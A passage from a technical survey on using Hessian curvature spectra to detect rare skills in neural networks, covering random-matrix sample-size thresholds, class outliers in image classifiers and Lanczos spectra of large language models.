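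One might have guessed that some fixed number of uses would be enough, however many other examples surrounded them. The last column shows otherwise. The number of uses needed grows in proportion to 1/p because every ordinary example adds noise and contributes nothing to the spike. If somebody could pick out the ten uses among the first 10,000 examples and measure the Hessian on those alone, s would be about 32. The outlier would be at 70 and the noise would end at 63, assuming that σ is the same on these examples. (The formulas are exact only for large samples, so this is a rough figure, as is the 4 in the table.)

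These sample sizes are also only the minimum for an outlier to appear. In the semicircle model, a squared overlap of 0.75 between the outlier and the true direction requires a spike of 2s. That requires four times as many examples, or 16 million for a skill with a frequency of 1/1,000.

For a language model, an example might be a passage of 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Longer passages do not help, because the loss on a passage is an average over its tokens. If only 20 of the 2,000 tokens involve the skill, the passage has about a hundredth of the curvature that those 20 would have alone. As long as uses are rare, lengthening the passages raises p, the chance that a passage contains the skill, and lowers h, the curvature of a passage that does, by about the same factor.

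Measuring one part of the network at a time can reduce the number of examples needed, but only if the skill is concentrated in one part. Suppose the network has ten layers of equal size and the whole skill is in one of them. Measuring the curvature of that layer alone reduces P tenfold and leaves the spike intact, so the auditor needs 400,000 examples instead of 4 million. But if the skill is spread evenly over all ten layers, each layer contains only a tenth of the spike, and the auditor needs 40 million examples.

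### Skills that share directions with common ones

The rule assumes that the loss on ordinary examples is flat along u, which is probably not quite true, because a model answering chemistry questions uses the same grammar and arithmetic as it does everywhere else.

Suppose ordinary examples have curvature 100 along a direction w and are flat in all others. A skill with h = 50 and p = 1/10 has its curvature along u, at an angle θ to w. If u and w are perpendicular, the true Hessian has eigenvalues of 90 and 5, and the second comes from the skill. At 45° the second eigenvalue falls to 2.4, so the auditor needs about four times as many examples as in the perpendicular case. At 18° it is 0.45, which is below the threshold for 10,000 examples. In general, the second eigenvalue is close to p·h·sin²θ when the common curvature is much larger than the skill's.

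When the angle is zero, there is no second eigenvalue. The skill only lowers the existing outlier from 100, its value on ordinary examples alone, to 95. An auditor who sees 95 has no reason to suspect anything. This failure is worse than the ones in the table because a skill that consists entirely of common machinery in a new combination adds no outlier, however many examples the auditor measures.

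A skill can also be hard to see because its curvature is spread over many directions. If ten perpendicular directions share the same total curvature of 50 equally, h is 5 in each instead of 50, and the number of examples needed rises a hundredfold.

### Skills the network performs with near certainty

We have treated h as fixed so far, but it depends on the probabilities the network assigns to its answers. With two possible answers, the factor q(1 − q) in the Gauss–Newton matrix falls about 25-fold as the network's probability q for the right one rises from 0.5 to 0.99. If nothing else changes, the number of examples needed rises by the square of that factor, or about 640-fold. The skill with a frequency of 1/10, which needed 400 examples, would then need about 255,000.

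Granziol and colleagues derive the form of the full Hessian when the loss is small. Every term in it is weighted by the probability of a wrong answer, so all of the curvature, including the contribution from the remainder of the Hessian, fades as the network becomes certain.

Some of the lost curvature may return if the outputs also become more sensitive to the weights. A network can become more certain by scaling up its weights, which steepens the slopes of its outputs, but this effect is limited. In a standard network without bias terms, the squared slopes grow at most as fast as the square of the score the network assigns, while q(1 − q) falls almost exponentially as the score rises. Between q = 0.9 and q = 0.999, the score rises from 2.2 to 6.9, so the squared slopes grow at most 10-fold while q(1 − q) falls 90-fold.

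Curvature probably drops less for open-ended text than for questions with one right answer. Even an expert chemist cannot predict which word another chemist will write next, so a skilled model should remain uncertain about much of the text, and that uncertainty preserves some curvature.

### Noise that does not fit the assumptions

The number of times a skill occurs in a sample is random, which adds an error that the model does not describe. With p = 1/1,000, a sample of 10,000 examples contains ten uses, give or take three, so the spike is 0.05, give or take 0.016. A batch of 128 examples has an 88% chance of containing no uses. This error lies entirely along u and moves many entries of the Hessian together, which violates the assumption of weak dependence. It matters less in large samples. With 4 million examples, the spike's strength varies by only about 1.6%.

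A single training example with unusually high curvature can also produce an outlier. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) uses a bound on the sampling error that does not require semicircular noise and includes a term for the largest curvature of any one example divided by the batch size. In the worked example, with a batch of 128, one training example would produce an outlier if its own curvature were above about 1,100. An auditor could mistake this outlier for a skill, but it should disappear in a second batch.

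The shape of the noise matters more than either of these errors. *Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory* (Baskerville, Keating and colleagues, 2022) notes that the bulks of real Hessians don't look like any of the standard shapes in random matrix theory and often have a sharp peak at zero. The earlier derivation of the threshold still works for other shapes. The threshold is still 1/G at the edge of the noise, but G is now averaged over the new noise eigenvalues.

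Suppose 99% of the noise eigenvalues are zero and the remaining 1% form a semicircle that ends at R. The typical size of the eigenvalues, s, is then 0.05R, and the simple rule would put the threshold there. The correct threshold is 0.99R, which is almost 20 times higher and takes about 390 times as many examples to overcome. An auditor would be safer finding the edge of the noise in the measured spectrum than calculating it from σ. For noise that averages zero, a spike stronger than the edge is always above the threshold.

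### Tests on image classifiers, 2020 to 2022

Researchers have tested the noise model several times, but they did not vary the frequency of a known skill in any of the experiments below. The results are therefore evidence about the noise scale s, but not about the step from p to p·h.

Granziol and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network with 15.3 million weights on 45,000 images from CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. At points throughout training, they computed the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian on the full training set and on ten batches of 128 images. They also estimated σ and used the theory to predict the batch eigenvalue from the full-set eigenvalue. The predictions were within one standard deviation of the measured averages for both the Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix, and the covariance type of noise fitted better than the semicircle type.

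This is a fairly easy test of the theory. The batch values varied a lot, and the corrections the theory leaves out are about 30% for a batch of 128. More importantly, the largest eigenvalue is the one least likely to be near the threshold. An auditor needs to know when a weak outlier disappears, but the experiment shows only that the theory can predict how far noise pushes a strong one outwards.

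In the same experiment, the noise changed during training. The variance of the Hessian grew slowly at first, rose steeply from epoch 161 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) as the learning rate decreased, and fell after about epoch 270. An estimate of σ from the middle of training would therefore give the wrong sample size for the finished network.

Granziol and colleagues also tested the theory indirectly, using the largest learning rate at which training remains stable, which depends on the top eigenvalue of the batch Hessian. They predicted that this rate should rise in proportion to the batch size up to a point. Accuracy held steady under this scaling until a small drop at a batch size of 1,024, and the network failed to train at 4,096. They took this as support for the theory, but it fits the semicircle version poorly. In that version, s²/λ is smaller than λ for any spike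 above the threshold, so noise can at most double the top eigenvalue, and below the threshold the top eigenvalue falls only as 1/√B. The covariance version fits better because it shifts the whole bulk up by about τ²P/B, which shrinks in proportion to 1/B.

To test whether the true Hessian differs much from the one measured on the training set, the same authors enlarged the set a hundredfold with flipped and shifted copies of the images. The extreme eigenvalues shrank slightly, as the theory predicts, and the rest of the spectrum hardly changed. But altered copies are not independent examples, so they probably reduce the noise less than new images would.

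Baskerville and colleagues ran a more demanding test in 2022. They dropped the semicircle and allowed any noise whose eigenvectors are spread evenly over the weights, and they let the true Hessian have a small bulk of its own. Their formula for the position of an outlier is

θ + α/B^υ + (β/B^(2υ))·(1/θ + γ/θ²),

where θ is the true eigenvalue and the other constants are the same for all outliers and batch sizes at a given point in training. The semicircle model is the special case in which α and γ are zero, υ is 1/2 and β is Pσ². They computed the top five outliers on ten batches of each size for three networks: VGG-16 and a wide residual network (a design with shortcuts between layers) on CIFAR-100, and a small fully connected network on images of handwritten digits.

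| Network | Before training | During training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network | Excellent fit | Weaker fit | Good fit |
| VGG-16 | Excellent fit | Reasonable until about epoch 225, then worse | Almost complete failure at epoch 300 |
| Small fully connected network | Excellent fit | Poor from the first epoch | Poor fit |

An auditor examines finished networks, and the formula worked for only one of the three finished networks. VGG-16 is also the network on which the 2020 predictions had looked good. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the earlier test predicted a single eigenvalue at one batch size, while the later one had to fit five eigenvalues across many batch sizes with shared constants. But the sample-size rule requires an accurate account of how the noise falls as B grows, and the later test is closer to checking that.

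The number of examples needed depends heavily on the fitted exponent υ. Baskerville and colleagues report that the best value is generally not 1/2 and seems to change during training, although elsewhere in the paper they write that 1/2 gives roughly the best fit. If the noise scale falls as 1/B^υ, halving the frequency of a skill multiplies the examples needed by 2^(1/υ), which is 4 for υ = 0.5 but 5.7 for υ = 0.4. In the worked example, the skill with a frequency of 1/1,000 needs 4 million examples at υ = 0.5, but would need about 18 million at υ = 0.4 or about 720,000 at υ = 0.7.

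For independent examples, the variance of every entry falls exactly in proportion to 1/B, so a different exponent would mean that the noise changes in shape as well as size as the sample grows. The fitted value of α also suggests that the noise is more complicated than the model allows. If the errors average out, α should be zero. It was close to zero before training but generally grew during training.

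One part of the model held up fairly well in this test. The fitted term that measures how far the true Hessian is from low rank stayed small but nonzero throughout.

### Tests on language models, 2025 and 2026

Granziol varied the amount of text used to measure the Hessians of several language models. For a model with 1.5 billion weights and a dataset of news articles, the number of outliers grew with the amount of text, whereas in image classifiers it had stayed about the same. One would expect this growth if weaker spikes emerge as the noise decreases. It could also be partly an artefact, because the less computationally intensive form of the numerical method produces spurious copies of real eigenvalues. The experiments also used a single random starting vector and no repeats.

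When researchers replaced the same language models' text with random data, the outliers vanished, and in one case the spectrum looked like a squashed semicircle. This is consistent with outliers coming from structure in the examples. In the 12-billion-weight Pythia model, measured on text outside its training set, a larger sample shrank all the eigenvalues, as the noise model predicts. Some large negative eigenvalues remained, so they were probably not just sampling noise.

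Granziol and Juarev computed the Hessian spectrum of a smaller Pythia model, with 160 million weights, using the kind of text it was trained on. They used about 1,000 passages, then 30 times as many. The noise scale should have fallen by a factor of about 5.5, but the spectrum barely changed. They conclude that the variance of each Hessian entry is low. If so, most of the curvature visible with 1,000 passages was real, and sampling noise may be a smaller obstacle for language models than the worked example suggests. But a skill with a frequency of 1/1,000 would have appeared in only about one of those passages, and a change in one small eigenvalue would be hard to notice in a plot of the whole spectrum.

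They also measured a model with 120 billion weights but lacked the resources to repeat the measurement with different amounts of text, so the size of the sampling noise at that scale is unknown.

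## Class outliers in image classifiers and the fate of rare classes

Image classifiers are the simplest real networks for testing whether a rare skill leaves an outlier. A classifier uses its skill at recognising cats on pictures of cats, so the skill's frequency p is the share of images that show cats. Researchers also know the number of classes and can compare it with the number of outliers.

### Counting outliers and classes

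The idea that outliers come from the data began with tiny networks. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning: Singularity and Beyond*, Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016) trained networks to separate two clusters of points in a plane. The trained networks had two isolated eigenvalues with either 18 or 434 weights, and the extra weights only added eigenvalues near zero. When the clusters overlapped more, the isolated eigenvalues grew.

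Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, repeated this with up to 50 clusters and networks of 4,000 to 5,500 weights. To count outliers one has to decide where they end, so they tried three cutoffs: the largest gap between neighbouring eigenvalues, the largest ratio between neighbours, and the bend in a plot of the ordered eigenvalues. These are their counts for networks trained by ordinary gradient descent with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs:

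| Classes | Outliers by largest gap | By largest ratio | By the bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 10 | 11 | 12 | 10 |
| 20 | 4 | 21 | 21 |
| 50 | 50 | 51 | 49 |

In 13 of the 15 ReLU runs, the bend matched the number of classes to within one, but finding it takes some judgement. The match failed for networks with tanh units, which respond more smoothly. With 20 classes, the gap rule counted only three outliers and the ratio rule only four.

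Results from such small networks largely carried over to networks with millions of weights, although Vardan Papyan had doubted they would in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018). In *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020), he found about ten outliers in VGG11, a classifier with 28 million weights, on datasets with ten classes. The outliers appeared whether he measured the Hessian on training or test images.

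The match is not exact, though. *Hessian Surgery* found eight clear outliers for ten classes, where its authors expected nine, and the ninth eigenvalue was near zero. Papyan also links the average gradient over all classes to the largest outlier, but *Hessian Surgery* links it to a much smaller eigenvalue. If the count is uncertain by one or two even when every class is common, an auditor can't use it to detect a single extra skill.

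### How class averages produce outliers

Papyan explains the number of outliers by splitting the Gauss–Newton matrix into parts. For every training image and every possible label, he takes the gradient the loss would have if that label were correct. He multiplies each gradient by its transpose and weights the product by the probability the network gives the label. Summing these weighted products over labels and averaging over images gives the Gauss–Newton matrix. With ten classes and 1,000 images in each, there are 100,000 gradients.

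He then sorts the gradients into 100 groups by true class and supposed label, and averages each group. For each true class, he averages the nine groups with wrong labels to get a class mean. Each gradient with a wrong label is then the sum of the class mean, the difference between its group's mean and the class mean, and its own difference from the group mean. With the right weights these differences average to zero, so the matrix separates cleanly:

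G = G_class + G_cross + G_within + G_correct.

G_class comes from the class means and has at most C nonzero eigenvalues for C classes. G_cross comes from the differences between groups of the same class and has at most C(C − 2), which is 80 for ten classes. G_within comes from the variation between images in the same group and can have many thousands of nonzero eigenvalues. G_correct comes from the group means with correct labels, which are close to zero at the end of training.

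A simple case shows why the class means produce the largest eigenvalues. Suppose the network is nearly certain of the right answer, and the slopes of its ten output scores with respect to the weights are perpendicular and equally long. The nine wrong-label gradients for a cat image all contain the slope of the cat score, and each also contains the slope of one other score. Averaging the gradients preserves the slope they share but shrinks the other nine, which point in different directions. The class mean's eigenvalue is ten times as large as each of the cross-class eigenvalues.

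To test the decomposition, Papyan removed one part at a time from the Gauss–Newton matrix of a VGG11 network trained on 136 images per class from CIFAR-10. Removing G_class eliminated the ten outliers, removing G_cross eliminated a small separate group of eigenvalues, and removing G_within eliminated the main bulk. The cross-class group lay below the main bulk in this network and was visible only on a logarithmic scale. In a similar test on handwritten digits, the bulk of the full Hessian's spectrum came largely from the part of the Hessian outside the Gauss–Newton matrix.

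*Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum* (Papyan, 2019) compared the class means with the outliers for three network designs, three datasets and 20 training-set sizes. The outliers were close to the values predicted from the class means, with small deviations of the kind expected from random matrix theory.

### What the decomposition predicts for a rare class

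Papyan's experiments used classes of equal size, but the 2019 paper notes that with unequal classes, each class's contribution would be proportional to its number of examples. Suppose a class has frequency p, its class mean is g, and the network gives an average probability q to the right answer on its images. If the class means are perpendicular, the class adds an eigenvalue of

p·(1 − q)·|g|².

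This is the p·h rule with h = (1 − q)|g|². The factor 1 − q appears because only gradients with wrong labels enter the class mean, each weighted by the probability the network gives that label.

Suppose |g|² is 1,000 for every class. If a class makes up 10% of the images and the network gives the right answer a probability of 99%, the class has an eigenvalue of 1. A class that makes up 0.1% of the images has an eigenvalue of 0.01 at the same probability, but 0.5 if the probability is 50%. A rare class that the network has half learned can therefore be almost as visible as a common one that it has mastered.

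The bulk hardly changes when one class becomes rarer, because it comes mostly from the common classes. Once the rare class's eigenvalue falls below the edge of the bulk, the spectrum has one fewer outlier. An auditor would then see the same number of outliers as in a network that had never learned the class.

### Curvature and class frequency in a model with many classes

The closest measurement of this effect comes from research on optimisers, the algorithms that update weights during training. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) investigated why the optimiser Adam trains language models so much better than gradient descent. They suspected the large number of rare words was the cause.

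In one experiment, researchers trained a linear classifier on random inputs, with the k-th most common class having a frequency proportional to 1/k. Each class has its own row of weights, so they could examine the block of the Hessian belonging to each class. Before training, the blocks were the same for every class. As Adam trained the model, the total curvature of each block came to follow the frequency of its class. The blocks linking different classes were orders of magnitude smaller than those for individual classes.

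They also derive a formula for the block of a class that the model recognises with probability q:

q(1 − q)·p·(average of xxᵀ over the class's examples) + a term of order 1/C.

Here x is an input and C is the number of classes. The first term depends on frequency in the same way as the prediction from Papyan's decomposition, and also shrinks as the model becomes certain. The result requires p to be well above 1/C, so it does not cover the rarest classes.

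The second term suggests what happens to rare classes. Suppose there are 1,000 classes, all inputs have similar sizes, and the model gives 90% to the right class and spreads the other 10% evenly. A class with a frequency of one in ten then gets a curvature of 0.009 from its own examples and about 0.0001 from examples of other classes. A class with a frequency of one in 10,000 gets 0.000009 from its own examples and about 0.0001 from the others. More than 90% of the curvature in the rare class's row of weights would be unrelated to recognising it. A trained model probably gives rare classes less than an equal share of the leftover probability, which would reduce this problem.

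In another experiment, Kunstner and colleagues divided a set of digit images in half. One half had ten classes with about 5,000 images each, and the other had about 10,000 classes with five images each. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the half with rare classes, while Adam learned from both. They argue that the sharpest directions limit the step size, and that steps that are safe for common classes are far too small for rare ones. Adam largely avoids this by rescaling its steps.

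Under gradient descent, a skill with little curvature in the average loss would often be one the network had not learned. Adam weakens this link, which makes auditing harder because a network trained with Adam can master rare skills whose curvature in the average loss is tiny.

### Measuring rare classes separately

A few researchers have measured the Hessian of image classifiers on one class at a time. They used long-tailed datasets, in which a few "head" classes have many images each and many "tail" classes have few.

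*Escaping Saddle Points for Effective Generalization on Class-Imbalanced Data* (2022) found few negative eigenvalues for a head class but many positive and negative ones for a tail class. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) includes the same analysis. Both argue that one has to examine classes separately to see what kind of solution the network has reached.

These results fit the idea that averaging hides the curvature of rare classes, but they don't show that a mastered skill has high curvature. Negative eigenvalues can only come from the remainder, so the tail class's curvature is partly a sign that the network had not finished learning that class. The negative curvature also depended on the training method. For some of the rarer classes, it appeared only after epoch 160, when training began to give rare classes more weight.

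*Long-tailed Recognition with Model Rebalancing* (2025) compares classes on four curvature measures, including the top eigenvalue and the sum of the eigenvalues, by dividing the largest class value by the smallest. Its training method brought all four ratios closer to one. *OFBD* (2026) measured head and tail classes separately in networks trained on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100. A method designed to reduce the influence of image backgrounds lowered the top eigenvalue for both groups. Class frequencies were the same for every training method in that comparison, so curvature depends on how a network was trained as well as on what it can do.

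The most direct test of the prediction would be to train the same network with one class at several frequencies and track that class's outlier in the average Hessian. None of these experiments does this, though it would take little compute with a ten-class dataset.

### Exact eigenvalues in linear networks

Linear networks, which multiply the input by one weight matrix after another, are simple enough to calculate the whole spectrum. Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, do this for squared error. They assume that the inputs are whitened, meaning rescaled to vary equally in every direction, and that the layers share the same strengths (singular values). If the network fits every label exactly and the inputs have unit scale, their formulas give a class of frequency p an eigenvalue of

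L·p^(1 − 1/L),

where L is the number of layers. The results for a common class and a rare one are:

| Layers | Class with p = 0.1 | Class with p = 0.001 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.063 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.022 | 32 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 0.020 | 63 |

The rare class is 100 times less frequent, but its eigenvalue falls by a smaller factor because the inputs are whitened. Whitening makes the inputs vary equally in every direction, which requires stretching a rare class's inputs until their squared length along the class's direction is 1/p, where p is the class's frequency. The conditional curvature h is therefore larger for rarer classes, which partly makes up for their low frequency. The inputs of real networks are not stretched in this way to favour rare skills.

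Singh and colleagues tested their theory on 5,000-image subsets of three datasets, enlarging one class and measuring the top eigenvalue. As predicted, the top eigenvalue grew with the share of the largest class. It also did so with a standard random initialisation, and networks with tanh units behaved similarly. But the theory failed when the inputs were not whitened, and the top eigenvalue no longer varied consistently with that share. The geometry of the images evidently can matter more than the frequency of the classes. The experiments concern the most common class, so they are only indirect evidence about rare ones.

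### Rare classes in noisy, high-dimensional data

The linear theory has no sampling noise. Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues (2025) add it in *Local geometry of high-dimensional mixture models* by studying classes that are clouds of random points around different centres. They give an exact calculation of the bulk and the outliers as the number of examples N and the number of dimensions d grow together.

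The simplest case is a linear classifier whose weights are all zero. Its Hessian is then proportional to the average of xxᵀ over the examples. Suppose the class centres are perpendicular and have length one, and the points vary around them with variance v in every direction. Each class adds an excess variance of p along the direction of its centre. By the threshold for covariance matrices, it produces an outlier only if

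p > v√(d/N).

For classes of equal size, this agrees with the threshold that Ben Arous and colleagues prove. With v = 1/3 and four examples per dimension, a class has to make up more than a sixth of the data. A class that makes up 10% of the data needs about 11 examples per dimension, and one that makes up 1% needs about 1,100. As before, halving the frequency quadruples the number of examples needed, although in this model the noise comes from the data themselves.

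With equal classes, the Hessian block for one class starts with a single outlier value shared by all k class directions. Early in training, this value splits. One eigenvalue grows and its eigenvector lines up with the block's own class, while the other k − 1 eigenvalues shrink. A class close to the threshold could therefore gain an outlier during training.

The same work describes outliers unrelated to the classes. If the weights start at random values instead of zero, some outlier eigenvectors can align with the weights and be perpendicular to every class centre. Ben Arous and colleagues credit Liao and Mahoney (2021) with an earlier analysis of when outliers exist in generalised linear models, whose predictions depend on a weighted sum of the inputs. Under some conditions, these models have no outliers.

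### Outliers from depth

*Depth, Not Data* argues that outliers need not come from an imbalance in the data. The L-fold gap between its two groups of eigenvalues appears even with whitened inputs and perfectly balanced targets, and simulations with two to seven layers agree closely. The paper acknowledges that unbalanced data can also split the spectrum.

This model gives too many outliers to match those found in image classifiers. If the targets involve r independent directions, the upper group has r² eigenvalues. That would be 100 for ten classes, but Papyan found about ten outliers. The model may not apply to those networks, because it uses squared error and has no nonlinear units.

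Depth does matter for rare classes. The formulas of Singh and colleagues also give an eigenvalue of p^(1 − 1/L) for every pairing of a class with an input direction that the network ignores. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 input values, so each class has about 3,000 of these eigenvalues. In a four-layer network, a class with p = 0.1 has its own eigenvalue at 0.71 and these others at 0.18. A class with p = 0.001 has its own eigenvalue at 0.022, well below the common class's thousands of eigenvalues at 0.18.

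By this calculation, a class in a network with L layers stands above the common class's lower group only if its frequency is more than L^(−L/(L − 1)) times that of the common class. The threshold is 25% for two layers and about 16% for four. This model has no sampling noise, so more examples would not lower the threshold.

### Outliers from symmetry

Arjevani instead proposes that the outliers come from broken symmetry. In some slightly altered setting, such as one with a modified architecture or data distribution, the Hessian is highly symmetric, which forces many eigenvalues to be exactly equal. The real setting breaks this symmetry, and the equal eigenvalues separate into the observed clusters and outliers.

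Suppose, for example, that ten classes are interchangeable, so that a 10 × 10 matrix has 10 in every diagonal entry and 1 everywhere else. Nine of its eigenvalues equal 9 and one equals 19. Small differences between the classes would make the nine equal eigenvalues slightly different from one another. Similarly, in Arjevani's analysis of data with k clusters, an eigenvalue shared by k − 1 directions splits into k − 1 outliers.

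This account has an advantage over random matrix theory, which is exact only for very large matrices. The pattern appears even in the 18-weight network of Sagun, Bottou and LeCun, and Arjevani's argument works for networks of fixed size. Arjevani also objects that random-matrix models assume a certain kind of matrix without explaining why a particular trained network should have it.

For rare classes, though, the explanations based on symmetry and class means can both hold. If one of the ten classes in the small matrix becomes 100 times rarer, its diagonal entry and its other entries all fall to 0.1. The matrix then has eight eigenvalues equal to 9, one near 18 and one near 0.1. The rare class no longer produces an eigenvalue similar to the others, as the decomposition predicts. Symmetry explains why interchangeable classes produce similar outliers, but a very rare class is no longer interchangeable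 with the rest.

### Telling a skill from an effect of the architecture

Given an outlier λ with eigenvector v, one can calculate how much each class contributes to it. The Hessian is an average over classes, so

λ = Σ p_c·(vᵀH_c v),

where H_c is the Hessian measured only on class c. This needs one multiplication by the Hessian per class and no further training.

Suppose an outlier eigenvalue of 10 appears in a network with ten equally common classes. If cats contribute 9.5 of the 10, the outlier mostly reflects how the network handles cats. If every class contributes about 1, it reflects something all the classes share, such as common features or the depth of the network. Doubling the share of cats in the measured images, with the weights fixed, can distinguish the two cases. The curvature along the outlier's eigenvector v should rise to about 19 if cats produce most of it and stay near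 10 if all classes contribute equally.

Someone who can retrain the network could also vary the number of layers. In the linear model of *Depth, Not Data*, the ratio between the two groups grows in proportion to depth even when the data don't change. For outliers that come from the weights themselves, as in the random initializations studied by Ben Arous and colleagues, one could compare their eigenvectors with the current weights.

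In real networks, each outlier probably won't correspond to a single class. *Hessian Surgery* moved a trained network a small distance along each outlier direction and recorded the accuracy on each class. Moving one way along the sharpest direction raised accuracy on cats, frogs and dogs and lowered it on planes and horses. Another direction raised accuracy on cats but lowered it on dogs. Although there were nine directions for ten classes, none was specific to cats, and their effects on class accuracy amounted to only about four independent patterns.

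The same paper reports that when the weights were moved a long way through the bulk, in 20 steps, the accuracy on every class stayed within 0.2 percentage points. It takes this as a sign that what distinguishes the classes is concentrated in the outlier directions. But 20 steps can explore very few of the network's 23.6 million dimensions, and all ten classes were common. A direction that served only a rare class could lie in the bulk without being disturbed by these steps.

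## Curvature spectra of language models up to 120 billion parameters

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens and, unlike an image classifier, has skills that nobody has listed. Its Hessian is also too large to store. For a model with 120 billion parameters, the matrix has about 1.4 × 10²² entries, which would fill 58 billion terabytes. Researchers therefore infer the spectrum by multiplying the Hessian by a small number of vectors, without forming the full matrix.

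### Reading a spectrum from a few products

The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v. One can estimate it by computing the gradient a short step ahead and a short step behind:

Hv ≈ (g(w + εv) − g(w − εv))/(2ε),

where g is the gradient and ε the step size. This takes two gradient passes, however many weights there are. On the mixed set of news and chemistry, for example, the vector (1, 0) gives (1, 0.98), the first column of the toy network's Hessian.

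An older method computes g·v and differentiates the result, which gives Hv with no step size to choose. But it needs more memory and fails with the usual software for splitting a large model across many processors, so Granziol and Juarev use the two-gradient version.

The Lanczos recurrence turns such products into estimates of eigenvalues:

1. Pick a random vector q₁ of length one and compute Hq₁.
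2. Record α₁ = q₁·Hq₁, the curvature along q₁.
3. Subtract from Hq₁ its component along q₁. Record the length β₁ of the remainder, and rescale the remainder to length one to get q₂.
4. Do the same with q₂ and each later vector, also subtracting the component along the vector before it.

After m steps, the α's form the diagonal of a small m × m matrix, and the β's fill the entries directly above and below it. The matrix's eigenvalues, called Ritz values, approximate eigenvalues of the Hessian, and the outermost ones usually become accurate first.

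In the toy network, starting from (1, 0), the first step gives α₁ = 1 and β₁ = 0.98, and the second gives α₂ = 1. The Ritz values are then 1.98 and 0.02, which are the exact eigenvalues. Stopping after one step gives a single Ritz value of 1, which is the average of the two and matches the curvature of neither the news direction nor the chemistry direction.

Stochastic Lanczos quadrature also estimates how many eigenvalues each Ritz value represents. Each Ritz value has a weight, the squared first entry of its eigenvector of the small matrix, and the weights sum to 1. The squared overlap between a random starting vector and each of the Hessian's P eigenvectors averages 1/P, so a Ritz value with a weight of 5/P represents roughly five eigenvalues.

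### What m steps can resolve and what they cost

One starting vector, or probe, gives at most m Ritz values after m steps. They match the spectrum's overall statistics well because m steps reproduce its first 2m − 1 moments (the averages of λ, λ², λ³ and so on). But ten Ritz values cannot represent billions of eigenvalues individually. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* gives a rule of thumb that the smallest eigenvalue m steps can resolve is λ₁/m², where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. If the spectrum has large eigenvalues of both signs, the method has to resolve both ends, which roughly halves the effective number of steps.

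Rounding errors limit the number of steps, m. In exact arithmetic, each new vector is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, but on a computer this property gradually fails and the recurrence finds the same eigenvalue again. Granziol saw several of these "ghost" eigenvalues within 25 steps and recommends fewer than 20 unless one can correct the problem. Re-orthogonalisation corrects it by subtracting, at every step, the new vector's components along all the earlier vectors, so the computer has to store those vectors.

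*A Defense of the Quadratic Model* did this for 1,200 steps on a model with 168 million weights. The stored vectors took up about 750 gigabytes, spread over 16 GPUs. By the rule of thumb, 1,200 steps resolve eigenvalues about 1.4 million times smaller than the largest. For a model with 120 billion weights, the same number of vectors would take up 576 terabytes.

Computing time grows with the number of matrix-vector products. Granziol reports 24 GPU-hours per product, or 240 for a ten-step spectrum. Granziol and Juarev later cut the time per product on a 32-billion-parameter model from 90 seconds to 22 on eight GPUs, and found that the Lanczos steps add less than 2% to the computing time for the products.

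Measuring sharpness as a single number takes much less compute than estimating a curvature spectrum. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) tracks sharpness in models with up to 7 billion weights, using fewer than ten forward passes once the direction of the next training update is known. This is useful for keeping training stable, but a measure of overall sharpness would not detect an additional direction with weak curvature.

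### A 70-billion-weight DeepSeek model

Granziol's software, HessFormer, produced spectra of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of a stronger model. The ten-step result below is for a quarter of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Multiplying each weight in the result by 70 billion gives a rough count of the eigenvalues it represents.

| Ritz value | Eigenvalues represented |
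|---|---|
| −82,222 | 1.6 |
| −81,375 | 0.8 |
| −50,411 | 0.3 |
| −36,873 | 3.4 |
| −22,339 | 2.2 |
| −7,015 | 14 |
| 0.0145 | about 70 billion |
| 4,249 | 26 |
| 11,932 | 1.4 |
| 21,408 | 0.6 |

The counts are rough because a single random vector may overlap more or less than average with any given eigenvector. The first two Ritz values differ by only 1%, so one of them may be a ghost. Nine of the ten Ritz values together represent about 50 eigenvalues, and the remaining one represents all the other eigenvalues.

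A rare skill's curvature would almost certainly be too small to resolve. With ten steps and large eigenvalues of both signs, the rule of thumb puts the limit of resolution at about 82,000/25, or 3,300. By the p·h rule, a skill with a curvature of 82,000 on its own examples, as large as anything in the spectrum, would still need a frequency of about 4% to reach that limit, even without sampling noise. A skill with a curvature of 100 in the average loss would be indistinguishable from the value at 0.0145, although 100 would be a clear outlier in some image classifiers.

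The large negative values surprised Granziol because moving the weights along the corresponding directions should lower the loss sharply, and training should already have moved them that way. The values persisted with more text, as far as the computing budget allowed, and also appeared on news articles.

The large negative eigenvalues may appear because the text was unfamiliar to the model. Granziol found that Pythia-12B kept them on text from outside its training set but lost them on its training data as the sample grew. Negative curvature comes from the remainder of the Hessian, which depends on the model's prediction errors, so there should be more of it where the model predicts badly. If so, these outliers reflect what the model has failed to learn and would not help an auditor find a skill it has mastered.

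### OpenAI's 120-billion-weight model

Granziol and Juarev applied the two-gradient method to the open-weight 120-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2025. They used 64-token sequences from WikiText-2, a smaller version of the same collection, and took ten Lanczos steps with ε = 10⁻⁴ and no re-orthogonalisation. The spectrum again had extremely large negative eigenvalues. They conclude that the model has not memorised this text and suggest that this may be related to why models make up facts. However, they call the plot only indicative because OpenAI has not published the training data.

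A simpler explanation is that the sequences are short. With at most 63 tokens of context, even a very good model will predict many words badly, and larger errors allow more negative curvature. Numerical error could also be responsible, and Granziol and Juarev's tests on a smaller model give some reason to worry about it.

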